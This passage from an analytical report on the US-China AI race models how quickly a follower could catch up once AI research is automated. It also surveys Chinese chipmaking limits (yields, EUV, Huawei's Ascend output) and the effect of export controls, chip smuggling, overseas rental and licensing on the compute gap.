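- **The amount of compute each side uses for research.** If the leader puts only half its chips into research, about as OpenAI did in 2025, and the follower puts in all of its own, a fivefold advantage falls to 2.5, and the follower needs 19 months instead of 27. Pooling has a similar effect. At the AI Futures Project's ratio of 1.5 to 2 for a pooled Chinese project, the follower needs 15 to 17 months.
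- **The starting point.** A follower that is seven months behind when the leader automates its research, about the average Chinese lag since 2023, would reach the leader's 12-month level after 34 months.
- **Copying of methods.** Suppose the follower gets half of the leader's discoveries for free and has to make the rest itself. It then needs only a little over 13 months. If it could copy 55 percent, it would keep up completely, despite having a fifth of the compute. This assumes that copying takes no time and that the follower can make the remaining discoveries in any order, so real copying would help less.
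- **Theft of a finished model.** A follower that stole the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have equally good AI researchers at once. But it could still run only a fifth as many. If it stole the weights after 12 months and could also learn the methods behind them, it would draw level and then fall behind again, needing 27 months for the leader's next 12.

Copying is probably the most important of these, because a modest amount of it cancels a large advantage in chips. Automated research might close some of the ways that methods leak. An automated researcher cannot take a job with a competitor, and a leader could use its best models internally without releasing them. But people would still supervise the work, and more valuable secrets would give rivals a stronger reason to steal them.

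Theft is different because the thief has to repeat it as the leader advances. A single theft closes the gap only temporarily. This fits the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which theft never quite closes China's gap.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers have automated much of their coding but far less of their research as a whole. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025, and that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic calculated that share by sorting its work into 378 types of task, weighting them by staff time and rating how far it had automated each one. It did not publish the list or the individual ratings,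 so outsiders cannot check the total.

OpenAI has said less about the share of research that AI does, but more about compute. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The company evidently thinks its AI systems are worth a good deal of compute that could have gone to experiments. However, OpenAI did not give the starting share, which may have been tiny.

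Writing more code doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but estimated that Claude made them only about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People often misjudge how much AI helps them, and one study found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers in early 2025. These figures measure people's productivity, but an AI company's progress also depends on how long its experiments take.

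Evidence on harder research tasks is mixed. In Anthropic's test of choosing the next step in a research project, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. But Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. They conclude that the gains have not reached the level needed for a takeoff but are probably approaching it. Epoch AI concluded in a newsletter of 9 October 2026 that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

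Anthropic's 26 percent figure gives a rough idea of how much extra inference compute can currently add. If it were the share of tasks AI can do, then under Tadepalli's formula, research output could reach at most about 2.2 times what people could produce alone, even with unlimited compute for AI researchers. The real limit may be higher, since AI also helps with tasks it cannot complete by itself. If AI could do 90 percent of tasks, the limit would be over 300 times what people could produce alone.

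## How long it takes to build chip supply without foreign tools

A developer that falls behind in automated research because it has too few chips may try to get more. China can't count on buying them, so it has to make many of its own. It must build and equip factories and learn to run them well, then do much the same for memory and packaging. Chinese chipmakers still rely heavily on foreign tools, and replacing those tools would take much longer than adding another factory.

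### From an empty site to a finished chip

Huawei took about 20 months from clearing the land for the Horinger data center to opening its first building. A chip factory also needs cleanrooms and much more specialized equipment. In the United States, TSMC has committed to three plants in Arizona and agreed to add four more by 2028, while Samsung and Intel are building elsewhere. But Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that the projects under way would raise American capacity by only about half by 2030, to roughly 10 percent of world output. According to *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, one Arizona factory is running, but problems with training, permits and suppliers remain.

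China is expanding faster. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and below by the end of 2025. They expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, growth of a third each year, and called these figures conservative. Huawei is also building factories. It bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest buyer, spending $7.3 billion a year.

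A factory with all its tools in place still has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometers was below 50 percent, against 90 percent at TSMC. The Center for a New American Security put SMIC's at 26 percent in September 2026, according to Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. This doesn't necessarily mean that SMIC got worse, because yield depends heavily on the size of the chip. If defects fall at random, the share of dies (single pieces of silicon) without any is

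yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of Huawei's phone dies work, at 137 square millimeters each. With the same density of defects, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work.

This is probably why Huawei shrank the two processor dies in its AI chips from about 665 square millimeters each in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950. At the defect rate in the example, that would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent. But the smaller dies make the 950 slower at arithmetic than the older 910C.

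Even a mature production line takes months to change how many finished chips it supplies. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the AI chip that uses it.

### Why EUV is hard to replace

DUV machines print with light at a wavelength of 193 nanometers, and EUV machines use light at 13.5 nanometers. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the shorter wavelength can print finer patterns in fewer steps. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light better.

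SMIC depends on multi-patterning, in which a chipmaker prints features too fine for one DUV exposure by dividing the pattern among several precisely aligned exposures. Every extra pass takes up machine time and adds a chance of error. If a layer needs four passes instead of one, a machine can finish only about a quarter as many such layers in the same time. For illustration, if each of 30 extra steps spoiled 1 percent of the chips, the process would lose 26 percent of them.

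A government willing to pay for low yields and slow production can still get fairly advanced chips this way. Patel and colleagues say that ASML's NXT:1980 immersion machine, which China could still buy in 2025, can make 7-nanometer-class chips and probably somewhat better ones. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects both companies to improve and the twofold difference to last through 2030.

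Making EUV light is difficult. A laser produces it by hitting microscopic droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second. Most materials absorb the light, so the machine needs extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. According to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, ASML worked on the light source for more than 20 years with the German laser maker TRUMPF and the American company Cymer, which it bought in 2013.

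### China's own lithography machines

China would struggle to replace even its imported DUV machines. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese production at five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. At that rate, China would need 26 years to match one year of ASML's output.

Reports of Chinese progress should be read with some caution. Kwang and Lee write that China has reportedly begun mass-producing immersion lithography machines. But according to Heffernan, no chipmaker has put into use the 28-nanometer immersion machine that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced in 2023.

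China also has a prototype EUV machine. A team that included former ASML engineers completed it in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, according to a December 2025 Reuters report cited by the Tribune. The machine could generate EUV light, but James reported in August 2026 that it had still not produced a working chip. Beijing wanted it to produce chips by 2028, but people familiar with the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

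Later that month a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, presented a separate EUV light source. The company says the device produces more than 15 watts from a 1,000-watt laser, whereas a commercial machine needs roughly 500 watts of EUV light. At the stated efficiency of just over 2 percent, producing 500 watts would take a laser of nearly 25,000 watts, before any losses in collecting the light. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares the device's output to the roughly 10 watts of ASML's demonstration machines in 2007. That comparison may overstate Langdao's progress, because the company seems to have measured the light where it is produced and not after collection. Langdao didn't switch the device on at the trade fair, so outsiders can't check its claims.

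Experts doubt that China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within the next decade, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). That may be too pessimistic, since China is copying a machine it knows can work, with help from people who built the original. But the 2028 and 2030 dates are for making chips with a prototype. Running many machines reliably in factories would take longer, so EUV probably won't add much to China's chip supply before the early 2030s.

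### How a fourfold gap becomes a 25-fold gap

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is far larger than the gap in numbers.

| 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 3.9 times |
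| Average H100e per chip | 3.9 | 0.59 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100e | 23 million | 0.88 million | 26 times |

Epoch AI rounds the total to 25 times. Huawei's average is low because an Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, and a 910C has about three quarters.

Huawei's production depends mainly on memory, so Epoch AI estimated it by adding up the memory Huawei could get:

| Memory | Chips it supports |
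|---|---|
| Slower memory, without HBM | 750,000 Ascend 950PRs |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 Ascend 950DTs |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 Ascend 950DTs |

Chinese HBM supports only 16 percent of Huawei's chips. The chip total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but the split by HBM source is uncertain. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative because it inferred them from unusual revenue at two distributors.

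### How the estimates compare

Estimates of Huawei's production differ by a factor of several, mostly because they make different assumptions about memory.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Assumption for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Continued growth |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | Twice the median case |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | Only Chinese HBM |
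| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | All the sources of memory above |

McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished Huawei chips for 2025. But Patel and colleagues, who work at SemiAnalysis, gave 805,000 for 2025, and their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026. McGuire also describes his high case for 2025 as twice the highest public estimates, but it is about what SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI think Huawei made. His conclusion still holds, because even 800,000 chips had only about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year.

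Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 as foreign HBM ran out. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei planned to use it in half of its 2026 chips. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei designed it for prefill. A shortage of one component can therefore reduce how useful a country's chips are more than it reduces how many the country makes.

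Patel and colleagues also thought that, with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026, because SMIC had spare capacity to make processors. That looks less certain now that SMIC's factories are nearly full. SMIC could still make fewer phone chips and more AI chips, but if processors are also scarce, more memory would help Huawei less than they expected.

### The forecast to 2030

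For the years to 2028, Epoch AI asks how much Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Most of it would come from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. The calculation works as follows:

1. CXMT increases the number of wafers it starts for HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. These are SemiAnalysis's estimates.
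2. Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also gets everything from XMC, a smaller company that makes a tenth as much.
3. After allowing for yield and the five-month delay, Epoch AI divides the usable memory among the chips on Huawei's published roadmap.
4. For Nvidia, it starts from world HBM production and assumes that the company takes 52 percent in 2026 and 44 percent in the next two years.

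On these assumptions, Huawei reaches about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, while Nvidia reaches nearly 100 million.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing speed per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing speed | about 200 times | about 100 times |

CXMT's expansion removes much of the memory gap, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is the first Ascend chip likely to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei does somewhat better in memory bandwidth, with about 3 percent of Nvidia's total in 2028.

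The forecast is uncertain, partly because Nvidia hasn't settled the design of its 2028 chips, but Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times even at the extremes of its ranges. Huawei's share would be higher if it kept using slower memory or if it smuggled HBM. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, and still makes only 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. If other Chinese designers got as much computing speed from each gigabyte of memory as Huawei, China would make roughly one and a half times as much compute as Huawei alone.

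Epoch AI modeled a deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030 in which China starts 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year. That is 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's likely output in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably keep growing. But it is also 60 to 90 percent of all the AI compute in the world in May 2026. China could therefore remain far behind the United States and still have enough chips for anything that today's leading developers can do.

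### The more optimistic case for China

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72 Blackwell chips. Each 910C is about a third as fast as a Blackwell, but with five times as many chips, the system computes almost twice as fast as the rack, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 chips at the end of 2026. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion, faults the AI Futures Project for ignoring such systems in its forecast of compute production. It argues that Huawei's systems could in principle rival Nvidia's within one to three years, if cost didn't matter and everything worked.

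Larger systems make better use of chips but don't increase their number. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the larger ones by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable racks from Nvidia. Epoch AI says the 8,192-chip system can't give every pair of chips a fast connection, so its performance will depend on software that keeps most communication between neighboring chips.

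These systems also use a lot of electricity, which China can supply more easily than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's computing equipment needs 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while OpenAI's data centers had about 1.1 at the end of 2025. Heffernan reports that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and that Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

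However, cheap power can't make up for a shortage of chips. At Horinger's rate, a year's production of 1 million H100e would need only about 2 gigawatts. Heffernan estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of China's data-center capacity at the end of 2026. Power may matter more as a limit on the leader. If American companies can't power all the chips they buy, the gap in working compute will be smaller than the gap in chip production.

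Huawei's plan for the 2030s is to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking fits more transistors above each square millimeter without making them smaller. China has an advantage here because its packaging companies have decades of experience, and export controls don't cover many of the tools for bonding dies. Huawei reports that its first phone chip made this way, released in October 2026, has 54 percent more transistors per square millimeter than its previous phone chip. By 2031 it wants to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process.

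AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and produce far more heat. In the earlier yield example, about half of two-die stacks of phone chips would work, compared with only about 1 percent of two-die stacks of 800-square-millimeter dies. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid many of these losses. Huawei doesn't plan to use this stacking technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack much denser dies in 2028.

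*Escape Velocity*, by the consulting firm Futurum, is more optimistic and expects China's AI chips to break free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028. It cites the growth in Huawei's quarterly AI chip revenue from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. But much of that growth relied on foreign dies and memory, so it is a poor guide to what China can do without them. There is a stronger argument for parity after 2030, when China might have EUV machines and plenty of HBM, and the United States might be short of power. But this depends too much on machines that don't yet exist for anyone to give a reliable date.

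### America's dependence on Taiwan

The United States gets nearly all of its AI chips from Taiwan. Even chips made in America have to go there for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. A blockade, a war or an earthquake could therefore stop most of the supply that keeps the American lead growing.

A war over Taiwan might hurt China more than the United States in some ways. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. The estimate follows chips through each country's whole economy, so it doesn't show which country would lose more AI compute. Huawei's AI systems also seem to depend partly on Taiwan, since Patel and colleagues think TSMC makes some of the systems' networking chips and server processors for shell companies. But *Taiwan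 war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would disrupt Chinese chipmaking less than Taiwan's.

Losing Taiwan wouldn't erase the American lead at once, because the United States would keep the chips it has. If it had 72 percent of the world's 20 million H100e, it would have about 14 million. If China added 1 million a year, it would need over ten years to make as many, longer than the chips are likely to last. At the rate in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, it would need about a year. Losing Taiwan therefore becomes a greater danger to the American lead as China's own production grows, unless the United States builds replacements for Taiwan's factories and packaging plants first.

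### What AI could speed up

AI systems that can do most computer work would help first with software, where Huawei is still years behind Nvidia. Epoch AI cites tests in which one inference program generated almost five times as many tokens per second as another on the same Nvidia hardware. China could make gains like this without waiting for a factory. AI could also help engineers design chips and find the causes of defects in production data.

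Raising yield takes physical experiments as well. If a change to the process takes five months to show up in finished chips, a factory can run only about five such experiments in sequence in two years, however quickly AI analyzes the results. The factory can run several experiments at once and test some changes on just part of the process, but each experiment uses wafers and machine time that could have gone to production. Developing an EUV machine also takes physical testing, because engineers have to find out whether its mirrors and light source keep working over long periods of use.

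Construction and tool production are harder to speed up, unless AI systems can also direct large numbers of robots. Suppose a new supply chain needs two years of design and analysis before four years of building, installing and testing can begin. If AI made the design and analysis ten times as fast, the project would take 4.2 years instead of six. A country that already had suitable factories could benefit from AI much sooner, by using it to get more working chips from each wafer.

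## How much restricted compute gets through the controls

Chips from Chinese companies provided only about a third of the compute available to China's developers at the end of 2025, by ChinaTalk's count. The rest came from foreign chips that developers bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad. American controls cover all three channels, but a good deal of compute still gets through.

### How the rules have changed

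Washington has loosened its controls several times since it introduced them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Under American pressure, the Netherlands stops ASML from shipping EUV machines to China. Washington puts Huawei on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. |
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the tools to make them. |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the restrictions to more chips and tools. |
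| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a license for sales of Nvidia's H20. |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule. |
| July 2025 | Washington lifts the H20 restriction. |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 percent fee for the US government. |
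| November 2026 | BIS restricts overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies, and requires licenses for chip exports to five more countries. |

BIS described the 2023 rules as reinforcing those of 2022, which aimed to keep China from buying or making advanced chips. The much broader diffusion rule would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled some model weights, according to Morrison Foerster, but American companies and allied governments objected. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that without the diffusion rule, exporters needed licenses to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies rent computing power, were not among them until November 2026.

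The H20 episode shows that removing a restriction doesn't necessarily bring sales back. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents, before Washington required a license. In the three months before Washington relented, smugglers brought in over $1 billion worth of AI chips, the Financial Times reported. Beijing then restricted imports itself.

### Smuggled chips

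Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates of this total, one based on chips that went missing outside China and one based on the market inside China.

For the first, Epoch AI added up the smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, which involve about 282,000 H100e. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raised the total to include undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling has been detected, so it counts each known chip as four, which gives about 530,000 H100e.

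The second estimate, about 700,000 H100e, starts from the sellers. Trading in restricted chips is legal within China, so reporters could find 70 to 100 businesses offering them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for how many chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. The indictment traces only $510 million worth to China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the servers got there. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's checks accounted for only about 86,000 of them.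 Epoch AI allows that none of the missing chips may have gone to China.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible and based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Combining the two estimates also gives a narrower range than either one alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. Both rely on some of the same news reports and cases, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

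Customs records are consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e at the price per H100e in the Supermicro case. However, customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains AI chips.

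Earlier estimates are in the same range. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips for 2024, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the sellers from the same paper, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

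By Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Their computing power tripled from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e because smugglers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. There is no comparable estimate for 2026. Epoch AI thought the disruption of several large smuggling operations might reduce the flow, and the threefold rise in Chinese prices for H200 servers suggests that supply has at least not kept up with demand.

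### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in a foreign data center legally if it was not on a sanctions list and did not use them for a prohibited purpose. Data centers in Southeast Asia have increasingly served such customers since the 2022 controls. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an IFP projection, first reported by Nikkei Asia, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

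ChinaTalk's figures give a higher share, 36 percent at the end of 2025. But ChinaTalk was very unsure how much compute Chinese companies rented. At the low end of its range, 600,000 H100e instead of about a million, the share would be 25 percent. By its central figures, Chinese companies got more than twice as much compute from renting as from smuggling.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these channels a developer uses. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which American companies are not allowed to export to China. Even if he is right, the developers might have rented the chips legally.

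The new restrictions came after Megaspeed drew attention to both channels. The company rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and American officials suspect that it also diverted some to China. *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Commerce began investigating the company in 2024. Commerce did not add it to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By then lawmakers of both parties were criticizing the delay. When BIS (2026) announced the rule a week before the listing, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

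BIS counts data centers that share work over a network as one when it applies the rule's threshold of about 750 H100s. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review. Companies that were already providing this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

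The rule requires licenses, so its effect depends on how many BIS grants. BIS will decide case by case and has not announced a presumption of refusal. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts and products that people see online. That could matter a great deal to ByteDance, because recommendations are central to its apps. Still, Tencent's president expects the rule to slow the company's next model, which suggests the rule will restrict at least some AI development.

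The five additional countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips there unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary, in which case the exporter only has to report the shipment. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates now has a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. These requirements address smuggling as well as rental, because BIS can examine the buyer before the chips leave.

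Enforcement will also depend on the countries that host the data centers. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through its ports, and Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use. The Vanguard USA reports that Washington may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations if countries tolerate evasion.

### Licensed sales that mostly never arrived

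American companies applied to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports.

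An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, and an MI325X is somewhat faster. The approved chips are therefore equivalent to at least 880,000 H100s, about as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. They would also be better for inference than Huawei's 2026 chips, since an H200 has more memory bandwidth than any of them.

But a license only allows a sale. The buyer still has to complete the purchase, Nvidia or AMD has to deliver the chips, and Beijing has to let them in. The records list the approved orders as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

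Later evidence is harder to interpret. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the roughly 600,000 H200s that CNA reported waiting there had already passed the American controls. So had the roughly 10,000 that several big internet companies had each obtained. But Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Nvidia earned only $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October. Even if all of that came from H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, it would account for only 80,000 chips. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales elsewhere or in another quarter, or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

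Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China, so licensed sales in 2026 probably added tens of thousands of H200s to the compute Chinese developers can use, rather than the hundreds of thousands that BIS approved. The Hong Kong stockpile could quickly raise that number if it is as large as CNA reported and Beijing lets the chips in.

### What H200 or B30A sales would do to the gap

By McGuire's generous estimate, Huawei's 2026 output will be about 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power. That is about 0.9 million H100e if Nvidia ships 23 million, as Epoch AI expects. The H200s that BIS approved for sale would have roughly doubled this supply, and the 3.4 million that companies applied to sell would have multiplied it almost fivefold.

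The B30A is a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China, with about half the speed of a B300. IFP estimates that if no American chips reached China, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. Smuggling at the usual rate would lower that ratio to 10, and approving B30A exports would lower it to less than four. At a ratio of four, China would add six to eight times as much compute as it would without American chips. It would add six times as much if the B30As would otherwise have gone to American buyers, and eight times as much if Nvidia made them in addition to its other chips.

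IFP compares the compute added in a single year, which changes much faster than the total stock. If the United States had 72 percent of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Chinese developers could use the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's count, the United States had about 5 times as much compute. Delivering all the chips that BIS approved would have cut that ratio to 3.9, and delivering all 3.4 million H100e would have cut it to 2.3. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier conversion, the American lead would shrink by about one month in the first case and three and a half months in the second.

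The B30A is still hypothetical. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and Congress is close to writing a ban into law.

### Legislation in December 2026

Eastland reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the chip bills had a good chance of becoming law, but Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

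The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. Lau and colleagues describe a November version that would have made the ban permanent. Because the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, the administration could apparently keep licensing it.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of exported AI chips, either by location or through inventory checks. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said this might not be technically feasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can show American auditors where the processors are. Tracking would help officials find new cases of smuggling and help analysts measure the total amount smuggled, since the detection rate is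 the largest uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate. It would not locate older chips that lack a tracking mechanism.

The third bill, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking tools. It would have American officials negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then apply American restrictions to those countries' companies. ASML still expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year. Lawmakers softened one part so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China, rather than being banned from servicing them.

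### How much wider the gap would be under full enforcement

ChinaTalk's estimates make it possible to remove one channel at a time. The table holds American compute constant at 14.4 million H100e (72 percent of 20 million).

| Compute available to Chinese developers, end of 2025 | H100e | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All channels | 2.8 million | 5.1 times |
| Without smuggled chips | 2.4 million | 6.0 times |
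| Without chips rented abroad | 1.8 million | 7.9 times |
| Without either | 1.4 million | 10.6 times |

By this count, smuggling and rental together had roughly halved the American advantage. Closing both channels would add about three months to the lead at the 15-fold growth rate. That estimate falls to two months at the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges for both channels and rises to just over five at the high ends.

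The last row is close to the 11-fold advantage in the study Anthropic cites, which assumes that the US strengthens its controls. This similarity suggests that 11-fold is a reasonable estimate of the ratio of total compute between the two countries. The 11-fold figure is not comparable to IFP's 31-fold figure, which covers only compute added in one year, or to the ratio between the leading developers.

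The last row is somewhat too high because the table assumes that Chinese companies would not have replaced the lost compute. A company that could not rent or smuggle chips would have bought more from Huawei, if Huawei had any to sell, or more of whatever Nvidia could still legally offer. On the other hand, ChinaTalk counts Huawei chips as Chinese-made even when TSMC produced the dies inside them, so better enforcement from the beginning would have reduced that part of the total too.

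Washington also can't recover all of this compute by enforcing its rules from now on. It can cut off rented chips within months, which would move the ratio from about 5 to about 8. Smuggled chips will stay in China until they wear out, but they will matter less as both countries add newer chips. The 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's estimate were about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and would be about 1 percent a year later if the stock tripled.

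## Why export controls take effect late

Export controls on chips stop a rival from buying more but leave it with the ones it has, so their effect grows as the leader keeps adding chips and the rival can't. Stockpiles delay the effect further, and so does the time developers need to turn chips into a finished model. Controls on rented chips take effect sooner, because the owner of a data center can end a rental within weeks.

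### How a compute stock changes

A country's stock this year consists of the chips that survive from last year plus the ones it adds:

S(t) = s × S(t−1) + A(t)

S is the stock in H100e, s is the share of chips that survive the year, and A is the year's additions. Suppose at first that no chips fail. If a leader's stock triples every year, two thirds of it is always less than a year old. If a rival starts with a seventh as much compute and adds nothing, the leader's advantage grows from 7 times to 21 times after one year and 63 times after two.

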